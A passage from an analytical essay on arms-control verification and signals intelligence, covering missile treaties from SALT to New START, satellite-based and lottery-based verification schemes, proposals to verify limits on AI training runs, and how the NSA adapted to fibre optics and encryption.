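A further problem is that sabotage has to come early, as Pimpale notes, whereas a retaliatory missile is still useful after an attack. Once the leader has trained a sufficiently capable system, it can copy the system to other data centres, so destroying the original achieves little.

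Rivals also have to believe the threat to bomb their data centres, and carrying it out against the United States or China would probably start a war with a nuclear-armed state. Winter-Levy observes that leaders know what nuclear war looks like, while nobody knows how bad it would be if another country won the AI race. A government might well decide not to risk a known disaster to prevent an uncertain one. The case for taking that risk is weaker still if Goldstein and Salib are right that the winner could not rule the world while its rivals kept their nuclear weapons. Edward Geist of RAND rejects the premise that AI would make a disarming strike easier. He argues that AI may help states deceive one another more than it helps them see, which would make such a strike harder.

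Covert sabotage is the more believable part of the proposal, because it carries less risk of war and could slow a rival even if it deterred nobody. The threat of sabotage might also help with a treaty. Pimpale doubts that the leading state would accept limits on its AI or satellites, since only the other side would gain from them, but a leader that expected constant sabotage would also have something to gain from such limits.

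## Did new missiles make arms control impossible to verify, and what would AI change?

New missiles did not make arms control impossible to verify. Negotiators have had to find ways to check limits on missiles since the 1960s, and when several new missiles defeated the method in use, they found another, often by changing what the treaty counted. The last American–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons lapsed in February 2026 because of politics, not because of a new missile. AI should make missiles easier to count from space, but governments' promises to limit AI itself will be much harder to check.

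### From inspectors to satellites

From 1946 to 1970 the American government insisted that agreements to limit weapons include on-site inspection. The Soviet Union usually replied that inspection before complete disarmament was only an excuse for espionage, as Perry recounts in *The Faces of Verification* (1977).

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some doubtful sites. The talks failed, and the narrower treaty of that year did not ban underground tests. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither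 came from a seismologist.

Satellites offered a way around the dispute over on-site inspections. In 1960 Soviet spokesmen still called satellite reconnaissance unlawful, but in July 1963 Khrushchev suggested to Belgium's foreign minister that satellites could do the inspectors' job. By 1965 some American officials had concluded that they could verify limits on missile launchers without entering the Soviet Union. A missile silo is easy to spot during construction, since digging a single American Minuteman silo produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 1967 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, publicly suggested that the United States rely on "our own unilateral capability". Officially, Washington insisted on inspectors until 1970, when Moscow flatly refused them.

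The agreements of 1972 limited missile defences and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side would use its own satellites and other sensors to check the other's compliance. Neither would interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide weapons from them, though both could continue their existing construction practices. A similar American proposal for a freeze had failed in 1964. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites.

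Analysts verified Soviet compliance by studying satellite photographs instead of inspecting missile bases, which Americans never got to visit. They could count silos and submarines in the photographs, so the negotiators limited launchers but not warheads.

### Multiple warheads, trucks and cruise missiles

By the time of Perry's paper, satellites seemed unlikely to be able to verify limits on three kinds of weapon. The first was missiles with several warheads. Perry called the satellites' ability to tell them from similar missiles with a single warhead "nonexistent". The second was missiles on trucks, which could move and hide. The third was cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft. Adding 15 or 20 centimetres of fuselage for fuel could roughly double their range, and no feasible inspection would reveal how far they could fly.

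Negotiators dealt with multiple warheads by counting missiles by type instead of checking each one. Under the SALT II treaty of 1979, if any missile of a given type had flown with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted towards the limit on multiple-warhead missiles. A country could hide what was in a silo, but it could not easily hide flight tests in which several warheads separated and fell to earth. The rule overstated some forces, but it let both sides arrive at the same count. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both countries observed its limits until 1986.

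Perry thought a total ban on mobile missiles might be verifiable, but a numerical limit probably would not be. For example, if a treaty allowed 100 missile trucks and satellites spotted 30 on an average day, outside observers could not tell whether the country had 100 trucks and the satellites found 30 per cent of them, or had 150 and the satellites found 20 per cent. Under a ban, one clear photograph of a truck would prove a violation. If a cheater hid 30 trucks and each had a 5 per cent chance of discovery in a year, the chance that at least one would be found is 79 per cent. The cheater's crews also could not train in the open.

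### The treaty that critics called unverifiable

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a truck-mounted missile with up to three warheads that could reach nearly all of NATO's European members. NATO answered with 572 American missiles in Europe and an offer to negotiate (Anderson and Nelson 2019, *The INF Treaty*). In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, and Moscow refused. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials then realised they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American factories working on radar and stealth aircraft.

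The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Shortly before the signing, a critic called it "intrinsically unverifiable" in the Los Angeles Times article *Cruise Missile Ban Skews Ground Forces’ Balance*, because the Soviet Union could stockpile banned cruise missiles by calling them sea-launched. The treaty allowed sea-launched missiles, and troops could easily fire them from land.

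The negotiators had combined several measures, each making a different kind of cheating harder. Both sides declared where their missiles and related facilities were. In *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspectors, Harahan counts 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones. From July 1988, ten-person teams had 60 days to check those declarations. Other teams watched the missiles being destroyed, confirmed that bases had closed, and could return at short notice.

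A ban on existing missiles would mean little if a factory kept making new ones, so up to 30 Americans lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and monitored its gate day and night. A Soviet team did the same at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk still assembled a legal missile, the Topol, so the Americans used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the Topol's design. Gate monitoring could continue for up to 13 years.

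The INF Treaty allowed more than 340 inspections in its first year. By comparison, the 35 countries in a 1986 agreement on military exercises in Europe carried out five inspections in 1987. By mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet.

In *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* (1988), Halsted, a former American arms control official, wrote that politicians had oversold inspection. If inspectors visited a suspicious site and found nothing, the US government might conclude that the Soviets had moved the evidence. Halsted thought the Soviets would not cheat because they had no reason to hide SS-20s. They were free to build more Topols, which could hit any target the SS-20 could.

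Inspections and the lack of a motive to cheat would both lead to compliance, so we cannot tell from the record how much each contributed. The inspections did have a gap, since inspectors who visit only declared sites will miss undeclared missiles. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had some SS-23s, a banned type that Moscow had handed over before the signing and had not mentioned.

### Sea-launched missiles and a Russian violation

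The critic in the Los Angeles Times was right about the sea-launched missiles. Governments never agreed on a way to verify limits on nuclear cruise missiles aboard ships and submarines, which look like conventional ones and sit in closed launch tubes. Instead, alongside the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other every year how many they planned to deploy.

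The INF Treaty let both sides test sea-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land, an exception that later helped Russia break the treaty. By 2007 Russian leaders were unhappy that other countries could build missiles that Russia could not. Anderson and Nelson describe how Russia first tried to bring other states into the treaty, then secretly developed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. According to Dan Coats, then director of American national intelligence, Russia flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then a shorter distance from a truck. Together, these tests allowed Russia to develop the banned missile.

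Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so American intelligence found the missile by other means. Washington accused Russia publicly in 2014. In January 2019 the Russian defence ministry displayed the missile to foreign military attachés and said its range was below the limit. American officials dismissed the display for the reason Perry had given in 1977, that nobody can tell a cruise missile's range by looking at it. The United States suspended its obligations the next month and left the treaty in August.

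American intelligence detected the violation before Russia deployed the missile, which is early enough by the usual standard. But verification also depends on a response, and nothing the United States tried in five years persuaded Russia to give up the missile.

### The end of New START

The New START treaty of 2010 directly addressed the problem of multiple warheads. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile, the host country opened its nose, and the inspectors counted the bumps under a cover that hid the warheads' design. They could use radiation detectors to check any object the host described as non-nuclear. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

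New START inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In January 2025 the State Department still said "with high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but Washington never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister said that Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did.

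The United States and Russia now have no agreement to verify, although each can still watch the other's missiles. Satellites remain good at finding new launchers. In 2021, private analysts using commercial images found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. But satellites cannot detect a crew adding warheads to a missile already in its silo, and the United States and Russia could each add hundreds of warheads that way.

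Verification is lost if governments stop wanting it, but it is too early to say that they have. Kolinichenko's *Трамп допустил проведение инспекций ядерных арсеналов в США, Китае и России* (2026) reports that on 19 November President Trump said inspections in the United States, Russia and China would be fine as part of a deal. He also said then that cutting 2,000 American warheads would be hard.

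### Inspection by satellite, with the host's help

Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose a replacement for New START that Russia might find easier to accept. The older treaties only required a country not to hide its weapons from satellites. Under what Morić and Korda call "cooperative technical means", the country would bring its weapons out and show them.

| Weapon | What the host would do | What the satellite could check | What would stay hidden |
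| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silo missile | Open the silo door at a time the other side chose | Whether a missile is inside | A good dummy |
| Bomber | Paint a code on the wings or fuselage | Type, number and base | What it is carrying |
| Missile truck | Mark it and park it in the open at its base | Number at the base | Trucks away on patrol |
| Warheads on a missile | Take off the nose cover | Number of warhead-shaped cones | Whether a cone holds a nuclear warhead |
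| Warheads in storage | Lay sand, chains or radar reflectors on the roads | Signs that heavy vehicles have passed | The removal of a few weapons |

AI would do most of the routine monitoring. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and software could find the bombers at an air base in their images and count them by type. When the sky cleared, the system would point a sharper optical camera at the base to read the codes. Morić and Korda illustrate the counting step with radar images of the Russian air base at Dyagilevo.

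Software can also compare two radar images of the same ground. Each records the phase of the returning signal, which depends very precisely on the distance to the ground. The phases match if nothing has moved, but if a truck has crossed a sandy road in between, they stop matching along its tracks, so analysts can find that a vehicle passed without having seen it. Morić and Korda show tracks that analysts found this way near a Russian base before the invasion of Ukraine.

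How much satellites can verify depends partly on their cameras. The best ordinary commercial images show details about 30 centimetres across. In one of them, five bumps in a submarine's open launch tubes could be either missiles or seals to keep out water. American spy satellites can see details of 10 centimetres or less, which became public in 2019 when President Trump posted a secret photograph of an Iranian launch site.

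Morić and Korda accept that their system would at first be more likely to miss cheating than one with inspectors. They argue that it would still catch any violation large enough to matter, since loading a large missile into a silo takes about 12 hours and a lot of heavy equipment. Without New START's radiation detectors, though, satellites could not confirm that a cone was a dummy, so they could only set an upper limit on the number of warheads.

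### Showing restraint without a treaty

Podvig, whose work on Soviet missile accuracy undercut the idea of a window of vulnerability, has helped design a verification method that does not need a treaty partner. Patton and Podvig call it "demonstrative verification" in *Verification Without a Treaty*. A government makes a public promise, publishes a fixed procedure for proving that it is keeping it, and lets anyone with access to commercial satellites check.

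In the main example, a country with 300 silos promises to load no more than 100. It publishes the names of all 300 and makes a private list of 200 empty ones. It runs each entry on that list through a hash function, which turns text into a string of characters that nobody can turn back, and publishes the 200 strings. Each entry would also need a secret random number, or outsiders could hash all 300 names and look for matches.

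Twice a year, a public source of random numbers selects a string. Patton and Podvig suggest using the EuroMillions lottery, or a University of Chile service that draws on earthquake readings and Santiago's public transport data. The government then reveals the entry that produced the string, which anyone can hash to confirm the match, and opens that silo for satellites to observe.

Suppose the country secretly loads 150 silos. Only 150 are then empty, so if it puts 50 loaded silos on the list, each draw has a one-in-four chance of exposing it. The chance of catching the violation is 68 per cent after two years and 90 per cent after four. If the country cheats by only ten missiles, the chance after four years is about 34 per cent, so the method is much better at catching large violations.

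The cheater could do better by listing 50 of its empty silos twice, so that every silo it opened would be empty. To catch this, Patton and Podvig would draw two entries each time and reveal both, but they admit that the chance of finding a duplicate is small. In this example it is about a quarter of one per cent per demonstration. Drawing 40 entries would raise it above 80 per cent, but would also reveal to an attacker 40 silos that are not worth targeting.

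Patton and Podvig would draw the silo for inspection one day ahead, on the grounds that a crew could not remove the missile in time. But by their own figures, a crew needs several hours to remove the warheads and several more to remove the missile, which could fit into a day. The draw would have to be closer to the inspection, or satellites would have to watch the silo until then.

These faults can be fixed. The method could suit China, which has built about 350 new silos and, by outside estimates, loaded around 30 of them. Russia's display of the 9M729 persuaded few people, partly because Russia controlled everything about it. A public lottery and satellites run by others would take away some of that control.

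### What verification tells a military planner

The 40 silos illustrate a problem that Coe and Vaynman think explains why arms control is so rare. Monitoring that reveals more about compliance can also reveal more about how to attack. A deal has to make cheating visible enough to deter it, without giving the monitoring side a military advantage worth more to it than the deal.

A simplified version of their model has one country, B, that might arm in secret and another, A, that watches it. In any period a secret programme succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, A catches it with probability τ. The programme costs B an amount k, and success would be worth G. To keep B honest, A offers a reward R, such as trade or restraint in its own arming, and withdraws it if it finds out. B does better by complying if

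(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × R ≥ λG − k

If λ is 10 per cent, G is 50 and k is 1, the right-hand side is 4. Avoiding an arms race saves the two countries a total of 10, so A can offer a reward of at most 10.

| A's chance of catching a secret programme | Reward B needs | What is left for A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20%, from satellites | 14.3 | Nothing, so no deal |
| 40%, from better satellites | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| 50%, with some inspections | 7.3 | 2.7 |
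| 90%, with inspections everywhere | 4.4 | 5.6 |

Inspections everywhere look like the best deal for A, but if the inspectors also learn where B's air defences are weak, attacking B becomes more attractive to A. Once that advantage is worth more than 5.6, A would rather attack than keep the deal. B expects this and will not let the inspectors in.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern well before nuclear weapons. Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could easily see under construction. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while it was supporting plots against him. Washington took Iraq's obstruction of inspections at his palaces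 as proof of hidden weapons, but after the 2003 invasion American investigators found that Iraq had none.

AI changes the trade-off in both directions. It can help satellites detect more on their own, and in the table, raising detection from 20 to 40 per cent makes a deal possible without inspectors. But it also extracts more information from whatever a country agrees to show. The software that counts missile trucks for a treaty would be just as useful for finding them in a first strike, and regular displays would show a planner when the trucks are at base. Morić and Korda would let the host remove the markings before a truck goes on patrol, which helps only after it has left. The United States, which relies heavily on submarines, would give away little by accepting such a scheme, but China depends more on hiding its missiles and could reasonably see it as a danger.

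### Fooled software and forged pictures

Using software to examine images gives a cheater something new to deceive. An image classifier uses the pixels to score each possible label, then chooses the label with the highest score. Someone who can run the same software, or something similar, can work out which small changes to the picture would raise the score of a wrong label. In 2017 researchers at Google printed a sticker that made a classifier label a banana as a toaster. A cheater might similarly paint a pattern on a bomber's wings that makes the software label it a transport aircraft.

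Experiments like these mostly used everyday photographs, so they are weak evidence about air bases seen from orbit. A painted pattern also would not affect a radar image, and a human analyst would notice it. The danger is greater in images that nobody looks at because the software reported nothing of interest, but rechecking a random sample of them would help. If the software dismisses 200 images of a disguised bomber in a year and people recheck 1 per cent of all dismissed images, there is an 87 per cent chance that they see at least one of the 200. Older tricks, such as inflatable missiles, may still be better value for a cheater.

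Forged evidence can make it harder to act on a violation after detecting it. Perry noted that to stop a violation, a government usually has to reveal what it knows, which may expose how it found out. Morić and Korda see commercial images as the solution, because a government can publish them without revealing what its own satellites can do. But AI can now produce a convincing satellite photograph of a missile that does not exist, and a violator can dismiss a genuine photograph as a fake.

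A silo field stays where it is, so anyone who doubts a photograph can order another from a different company. Satellites could also sign each image digitally as they take it, which would expose later changes. Neither helps much when an event lasts a few hours and only one satellite catches it. A government with its own satellites can usually check a claim about such an event against its own records. Smaller countries and the public have to decide whom to trust, and they are often the ones an accuser needs to persuade.

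AI mostly changes where missile verification happens. People in the host country open the doors, software in the other country counts the missiles, and analysts review the doubtful cases. The part most at risk is confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead, which still requires someone to stand next to it with a detector.

### Verifying promises about AI

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, so its owner can easily copy it. The file gives no outward sign of whether its owner uses it to schedule deliveries or to choose targets, and an engineer can replace it an hour after an inspector leaves.

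In November 2026 Russia, China and the United States were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). An inspector in a command post could see an officer at the console but could not easily tell which software had ranked the warnings on the screen, and no government would let a rival examine the code.

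A promise about AI in nuclear command would resemble the pledges of 1991 and 1992, when Washington and Moscow promised to remove nuclear weapons from their surface ships without any verification. Patton and Podvig are certain that the United States complied, because its military plans and purchases are so public, but they are less confident about Russia. Checking a promise about AI would depend on the same kind of general openness, so the American side would again be easier to check.

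*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines technologies with both civilian and military uses to explain why some are harder to verify than others. Daley summarises its comparison of missile silos, which look like nothing else, with biological weapons. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. AI software is more like the fermenter than the silo.

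AI hardware, like a missile silo, is relatively easy to monitor. Training one of the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Proposals for verifying limits on AI therefore focus on chips and data centres. Negotiators made the same kind of choice in 1972, when they limited launchers because they could not see warheads.

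Daley outlines a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each government would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips, and some chips might produce cryptographic proof of their use without revealing what they had computed. A joint office would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask to visit a suspicious site. Daley describes the aim as warning, because the agreement would not stop either side from building anything.

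A threshold on training computation would become outdated faster than a limit on silos. Suppose that a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips for 100 days, and that better methods halve the required computation every year. After three years, 12,500 chips would be enough for the same 100-day run, which would fall far below the original threshold. A developer could also divide the work among several sites or countries. Newer systems can also gain abilities by using more computation when they answer a question, with no new training run to declare.

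Rivals would also have less time to respond to a secret training run than to a secret silo. Someone who discovers a silo halfway through construction has months to react. With a training run, as with sabotage, a rival has to act before the owner copies the finished model, so the records would have to reach the joint office during training.

Daley worries most that attempts to solve one of these problems will worsen the others. A rival could learn from chip records how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, which sites do secret work and how its best laboratory organises its research. Governments that fear this share less, which creates more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use the doubt to demand stricter checks, which reveal more. Better AI analysis speeds up this cycle because it can extract more secrets from the same records.

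Daley would design the monitoring to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and to let the monitored country verify what was collected. The sensor at Votkinsk followed this principle, identifying banned missiles without exposing legal ones. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system can limit leakage against a hostile state. Scientists took two decades to develop the monitoring for the 1996 nuclear test ban, and an AI agreement would need its monitoring sooner than that.

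Verifying very large training runs therefore looks possible for now, with chip makers and cloud companies controlling the decisive step. It will probably remain possible only while the most capable systems need rare hardware. No available method would verify the software inside a rival's weapons and command posts, so governments would be relying on trust there from the start.

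## Did fibre optics and encryption end the interception of communications, and what would AI change?

Fibre optics and encryption made it much harder to listen from a distance, but they did not end the interception of communications. American and British agencies turned to the places where cables come ashore, the companies that store messages, and the phones and computers on which people read them. By 2012 these agencies were probably learning more than they had in the late 1990s, when insiders warned that they would soon hear nothing. AI removes an old limit on how much of this material anyone can read, and it has begun to weaken some encryption. It also makes forgery easier, so the main difficulty may become knowing whether to believe a message rather than obtaining it.

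### The warning that the NSA would go deaf

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, did much of its Cold War listening by intercepting radio signals. Radio waves spread out, so a receiver in the right place can pick them up without the sender noticing. The microwave beams that carried telephone calls between towers continued past the receiving dish into space, where satellites could catch them. The agency also overheard Soviet leaders' calls from their limousine telephones.

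An optical fibre carries calls as pulses of light in a thin strand of glass. Light that meets the edge at a shallow angle reflects back inside, so hardly any escapes, and an eavesdropper has to reach the cable itself. In a New Yorker article, *The Intelligence Gap*, Hersh (1999) quotes a retired CIA officer who had wanted to keep a digger driver on the payroll in every poor country, to break the cable in a crisis and force the government back onto the radio.

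Encryption caused a separate problem for eavesdroppers. Two people who wanted to write in code used to have to share a secret key beforehand, and an enemy could capture the codebooks. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to agree on a key over a line that anyone could tap.

A toy version of the key exchange uses the prime number 11 and the base 2, which both sides announce. The first side secretly picks 3, works out 2³ = 8 and sends 8. The second secretly picks 4, works out 2⁴ = 16, and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 5. The first side then raises 5 to the power 3, and the second raises 8 to the power 4. Both divide by 11 and get a remainder of 4, which is their key. An eavesdropper has seen 11, 2, 8 and 5 but neither secret number, and with a prime hundreds of digits long nobody had a practical way to work out the secret numbers.

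The American government classed encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. When the programmer Philip Zimmermann gave away an encryption program that spread abroad over the Internet, prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. The Clinton administration offered to let companies export strong encryption if the government had access to the keys, and privacy campaigners attacked the idea. By the mid-1990s foreign companies were selling about 340 encryption products, so the restrictions were costing American firms sales without keeping the technology from anyone. In 1999 the administration agreed to relax them.

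In 1998, outside experts sent by the Senate intelligence committee to examine the NSA's most sensitive work reported that the agency would "go deaf" unless it completely changed how it collected intelligence. One official involved predicted this would happen within ten years. The group included Lowell Wood, the physicist who had expected satellites to expose submarines by 1995. John Millis, staff director of the House intelligence committee, told retired CIA officers that technology had turned from the NSA's friend into its enemy. India's nuclear tests had just surprised Washington, and one expert blamed the encrypted satellite messages that India's weapons scientists now used. The NSA's contribution to the president's daily intelligence brief had fallen by nearly a fifth.

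The agency also had more readable material than it could handle. Most calls, faxes and emails in 1999 were still unencrypted, but officials told Hersh that the NSA's software could make sense of only a tiny fraction of them. Managers had expected their storage to hold three years of intercepted Internet traffic, but it filled up in eleven months.

The pessimism continued after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Surge of New Technologies Erodes U.S. Edge in Spying*, Broad (2001) found experts who thought the United States had permanently lost its advantage. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists thought the NSA would probably never recover its full technical lead.

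### Was the alarm a ruse?

James Bamford, who had written the only book about the NSA at the time, did not believe the warnings about fibre. He told Drogin (2000), in *NSA Blackout Reveals Downside Of Secrecy*, that the places the agency cared about, such as North Korea, Kosovo and Somalia, were not moving to fibre, and that more traffic than ever was going through the air. He suspected the NSA of exaggerating the problem to confuse America's enemies and win sympathy in Congress. Diffie had a similar suspicion and pointed out to Hersh that it suited the agency for its targets to think it was in trouble, though this did not prove that it wasn't.

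The motive is plausible, because an intelligence agency benefits when its targets wrongly believe it cannot intercept their communications and is harmed when they are right. When the NSA's main computers crashed for four days in January 2000, its director, Michael Hayden, ordered the staff to keep the failure secret until it was over.

But the loudest warnings came from congressional staff, outside advisers and former officials. One person involved in the Senate study complained that the NSA itself told Congress it was fine and did not need to change, which would be an odd message if the agency wanted sympathy. Bamford was also probably wrong about North Korea. An American intelligence official told Hersh that the North Korean military had already moved its traffic from radio to fibre.

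Bamford had better grounds for doubting that fibre would defeat the NSA. A Senate staff member told Drogin that the agency did not know where to begin with fibre, but three months earlier the navy had signed an $887 million contract to modify the submarine *Jimmy Carter*. Drogin's sources said the submarine would be able to tap fibre cables on the seabed from 2004.

### Why the agency could not predict its targets' telephones

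*Dealing with the Future*, an article that an NSA analyst wrote in about 1996 for the NSA's classified journal, explains why the agency kept being surprised. By then hardly any target could afford to do its own basic research on telecommunications. Foreign armies and governments bought much the same equipment as everyone else, so the NSA had to predict the commercial market to know what they would use in ten years.

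*Dealing with the Future* tests how well experts had predicted new technology by grading a forecast from 1971. The forecast earned an A for cable television and an F for the picture telephone, and averaged barely a C. It did badly on three technologies that later gave the NSA a great deal of trouble. It mentioned fibre optics only in passing, gave little weight to packet switching (the method the Internet uses to break data into small addressed pieces), and missed mobile telephone networks altogether.

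Telephone companies had forecast no better with their own money at stake. A 1990 estimate was that 1.4 million American lines would use ISDN, an early digital telephone service, by 1994. In 1994, the estimate for the following year was 350,000. ISDN did well in Germany, where a monopoly could set prices and ensure that compatible equipment was on sale, so even a good forecast for one country could be wrong for another.

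The NSA had a fixed budget and no profits, so it could not cover several bad bets with one success, as a company can. The analyst thought forecasts could be trusted for about five years ahead. The safest course was therefore to forecast less and build new systems so quickly that the agency could wait until a target had started using a technology. This was also the hardest course, because Congress was unlikely to set aside money for problems nobody had identified yet.

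### Cables, companies and devices

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. Buchanan's *Nobody But Us*, a 2017 Hoover Institution paper, uses them to explain how the United States and its allies kept intercepting communications.

Fibre is hard to tap along most of its length, but a lot of traffic passes through a few buildings. Most of the big transatlantic cables pass through Britain. Messages between South American countries usually went through Miami, because old telephone pricing had made that route cheaper. According to one leaked NSA estimate, about 90 per cent of the world's Internet traffic crossed the United States.

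GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, collected at 200 points on these cables. At 10 gigabits a second each, those points could in theory deliver about 21 million gigabytes a day. GCHQ kept the content for three days and the records of who had contacted whom for 30 days. Telephone companies gave GCHQ access, some because the law required it and others more willingly.

Agencies could also collect messages from the companies that stored them. Under a programme called PRISM, the NSA used legal orders to obtain emails, pictures and chats from American firms such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. A Russian or Chinese agency could not do the same, because its own country's companies held far less of the world's data.

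Encryption still protected some of this material. The cryptographer Adi Shamir's rule is that attackers usually bypass cryptography instead of breaking it. The NSA did so by secretly shaping a published standard to contain a weakness, and by exploiting software flaws to get into devices, where messages are in plain text. Bypassing encryption had also been the advice in the 1990s. A 1996 congressional staff study called for the CIA to steal foreign codes for the NSA, and the NSA's former chief scientist Robert Morris recommended "burglary, bribery and blackmail".

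The NSA may have broken some encryption outright. In the Diffie–Hellman method, most of the work of finding the secret numbers depends only on the prime, and much of the world's software used the same few primes. Researchers estimated that a computer costing several hundred million dollars could do this work for one prime a year. Breaking the first prime would make it possible to decrypt traffic on two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks, the encrypted links that offices use. The agency was spending over $250 million a year on defeating encryption, but no document proves that it used this method.

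| Where the agency collects | What it needs | What weakens it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radio waves | A receiver in range | Fibre, encryption |
| Cable landing points | The cable company or secret access to the cable | Encryption between sender and receiver |
| Companies that store messages | Legal power over the company | Encryption to which the company has no key |
| Phones and computers | A software flaw, or the device itself | Better software |

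In the terms used here, interception relocated. The agency still obtained and read messages that its targets thought were private, but the decisive step had moved from the listening post to the cable station, the company and the phone. The Senate's advisers had said the NSA would go deaf in ten years unless it changed. It did change, so events did not prove their forecast wrong.

It is harder to measure how well interception worked. The NSA called the period a golden age of signals intelligence, and PRISM material reportedly appeared in the president's daily brief 1,477 times in 2012. Officials' reports on their own programmes tend to flatter them, but these were secret, so they cannot have been meant to fool the targets. They also suggest the opposite of the complaints made in 1999.

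### What the agencies lost, and the fear of "going dark"

A radio listening post needs nobody's cooperation, and its target cannot detect it. The NSA closed 20 of its 42 posts in the early 1990s. The methods that replaced them depend on companies, laws and secret flaws, and each method can stop working the day it becomes public.

They also depend on having a lead over everyone else, which people in the NSA called "nobody but us". The agency would leave a weakness in place if it believed only the United States could use it. Buchanan shows how this went wrong. In about 2008 somebody, probably the NSA, arranged for network equipment from the American company Juniper to use the weakened standard. Juniper's customers included NATO and the US government. In 2012 an unknown outsider, probably a foreign intelligence service, changed a few numbers in the code and took over the back door. Later, hackers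 used a leaked NSA tool to infect hundreds of thousands of computers, which forced parts of Britain's health service to shut down.

Most countries lacked the American advantages. A government that had relied on a good radio interception station, but had no cable hub or large technology company, lost much more from fibre and encryption than the United States did.

After 2013, technology companies began encrypting far more by default. With *end-to-end encryption*, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so a cable tap yields nothing readable and the company has no messages to hand over. The US government got very little from the messaging service Signal when it served a secret demand on it. In 2014 James Comey, the director of the FBI, warned that investigators were "going dark".

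The dispute reached court in 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to help unlock the phone of a gunman from a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after an outside company found a way in. The FBI later said it had been unable to open about 7,800 phones in one year, then admitted it had counted many of them more than once. The Washington Post put the true figure at 1,000 to 2,000.

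Critics of the FBI pointed out that encryption hides what people write but usually not whom they write to, when or from where. *Don't Panic* (2016), by a group convened at Harvard, added that household devices with cameras and microphones would create new evidence, and that many companies would keep reading their users' data because their business depended on it. Police who need one suspect's messages as trial evidence may still have nothing, but an intelligence service can usually get the same information from somebody else.

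The case against building in access for governments grew stronger in 2024, when Chinese hackers broke into several American telephone companies and reached systems that handled court-ordered wiretaps. American cybersecurity officials then advised people at risk to use end-to-end encryption, which Comey had complained about.

### Spies with a digital past

Digital records have made life harder for human spies. An officer travelling under a false name used to need only a convincing passport and cover story, because a border guard could check little more than the document. Fingerprint and face scans now link travellers to their earlier crossings, whatever name they used. An officer who has once visited a country as a diplomat cannot easily come back as a businessman.

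In 2010 a team killed a Hamas official in a Dubai hotel. The police traced the team through hotel cameras, payment cards and telephone records, and published the faces of more than two dozen suspects with the names on their fraudulent passports. After that, the suspects could hardly work abroad again. Britain concluded that Israel had misused British passports and expelled a diplomat.

Gaps in a person's history can be as suspicious as false details. In 2022 Dutch officials turned back a man who had come to start an internship at the International Criminal Court as a Brazilian called Viktor Muller Ferreira. They identified him as a Russian military intelligence officer. Brazil's police then looked for people who had genuine birth certificates but had left no other trace until adulthood, and found more Russian officers. Stolen databases also help identify intelligence officers. In 2015 the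 US government disclosed that hackers had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million current and former employees and job applicants.

Services have adapted mainly by using people who have real names and pasts and so do not need a cover story. They recruit foreigners who are travelling and then communicate with them online. The CIA publishes instructions in Russian, Chinese, Persian and Korean for contacting it securely. Russia has recruited strangers through messaging apps to carry out single acts of sabotage in Europe, so it loses no trained officers when the police catch the saboteurs. These recruits are less reliable than professionals and much harder to vet.

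AI could help build a false identity by writing ten years of dull, consistent social media posts in an afternoon, but it can't backdate them on a company's servers or change the fingerprints in a border database. Meanwhile, software that matches faces and travel records keeps improving, which mostly benefits the state that owns the cameras and databases.

### Reading everything

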